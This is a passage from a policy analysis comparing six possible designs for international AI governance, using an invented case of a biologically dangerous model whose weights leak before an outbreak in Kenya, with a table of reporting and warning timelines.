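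The United States takes part in many of the wider talks but has signed neither the Finnish-Norwegian Call nor the Paris Call. Its Treasury Secretary attended the Paris meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). It still officially rejects global AI governance, a position Michael Kratsios stated to the Security Council in 2025 and Trump repeated a year later. This position rules out an agency with authority over American developers but allows voluntary exchanges like the channel with China.

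### A dangerous model, a leak and an outbreak

An invented case helps to show how the six designs would differ in practice:

1. On 1 March an American developer finds that its new model gives beginners accurate advice on making a dangerous virus.
2. On 11 March a thief copies the weights. The company notices on 13 March, and by 15 March anyone can download the file.
3. On 29 April a hospital in Kenya admits several people with an unusual lung disease. On 2 May the government notifies the WHO.

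An attacker would have to move very fast to cause an outbreak within forty-five days of a public leak, and the outbreak may well be natural. The officials responding cannot tell at first whether it was an attack.

In the first ten days, the developer knows about the model's skill in biology, and so do the American and British institutes if they are testing it under their voluntary agreements. In a regime complex with no added coordination, none of them has to tell the WHO. A panel that reviews published research would not find out, and a coordinating council would learn only what a government chose to share.

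If the institutes had agreed to send their results, a joint AI-biology unit could have them within days and start working out what DNA suppliers should look for. The American institute might refuse, because the United States has left the WHO. The British institute could still send its own results if its agreement with the company allowed it.

An AI agency like the one in the Finnish-Norwegian Call would have the most to do at this stage. If the model had crossed a capability threshold, the agency would convene states before the leak. An umbrella body could give its AI division the same power to convene states. But ten days is very little time to repeat the test, bring governments together and agree on anything. The American government would also still decide whether the company had to guard its weights better. If the United States had not joined, the agency might not know about the model.

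Everyone can learn of the leak by 15 March because the file is public, but official reports could arrive later. The EU's code of practice gives developers that signed it five days to report a serious security breach such as stolen weights, so the report might not reach Brussels until 18 March. California's law counts stolen weights as a critical incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. The developers that signed the Paris Call promised to be able to shut down models they control, but they would not control the stolen copies.

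DNA suppliers would still need to know what the model can help with and which orders should worry them. Suppose a specialist needs three days to write this warning and each organisation takes a week to clear it for release. If the work starts on 13 March, a joint unit could send the warning on 23 March. An AI agency that had to send it through the WHO would need two clearances and finish on 30 March. An umbrella body could send it on 23 March if its director cleared it for both divisions, but not until 30 March if each division cleared it separately. If the attacker ordered DNA on 26 March, only a warning sent on 23 March would have reached the supplier in time.

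An agreement with the WHO might also be the wrong one, since the WHO does not regulate DNA suppliers. The AI agency would need further agreements with NIST and similar bodies in other countries. A coordinating council could meet within a day or two and ask one member to lead, but it would have little to tell suppliers unless the US government shared the test results. In a regime complex, someone at the company or a national institute might telephone the suppliers on 13 March. That would be quicker than any of the formal routes, but it is possible that nobody would think to do it.

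Once people fall ill, much the same health rules would apply under all six designs. Kenya, for example, has 48 hours to assess an urgent event, then 24 hours to notify the WHO. Its government decides whom to isolate, and the WHO's director-general decides whether to declare an emergency. In 2020 the director-general declared the COVID-19 emergency 30 days after the WHO picked up the first report from Wuhan.

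The designs differ more in how soon someone would check for a link between the outbreak and the leaked model. The joint unit's staff could run the model themselves and see whether its advice fitted the virus doctors had found. A match would give the police a lead but would not prove that anyone had used the model. A separate AI agency could do the same check when the WHO asked, and a council could ask a national institute to do it. The panel might study the case for a report a year or more later.

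Checking quickly has a drawback, because after a public leak people might suspect AI in every strange outbreak for years, and specialists whose whole job is to find links between AI and disease may find them too readily. WHO epidemiologists who looked independently for a natural cause would be a useful check on them. In an umbrella body, both teams would answer to one director, who might have to investigate an American company while asking the United States to help Kenya.

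| Design | Who outside the company could know before the leak | When DNA suppliers could get a useful warning | Who decides during the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental panel | National institutes only | Not from the panel | Kenya and the WHO |
| Coordinating council | The council, if a government tells it | After a meeting, if Washington shares the test results | Kenya and the WHO; the council can suggest who leads other work |
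| Joint AI-biology unit | The unit, if an institute sends its results | 23 March | Kenya and the WHO, with the unit's advice |
| Umbrella body | Its AI division, if the United States has joined | 23 or 30 March, depending on who clears it | Kenya, and the WHO or a health division that replaces it |
| Separate AI agency | The agency, if the United States has joined | 30 March, if it has to go through the WHO | Kenya and the WHO |
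| Regime complex | National institutes only | 13 March if someone calls, or never | Kenya and the WHO |
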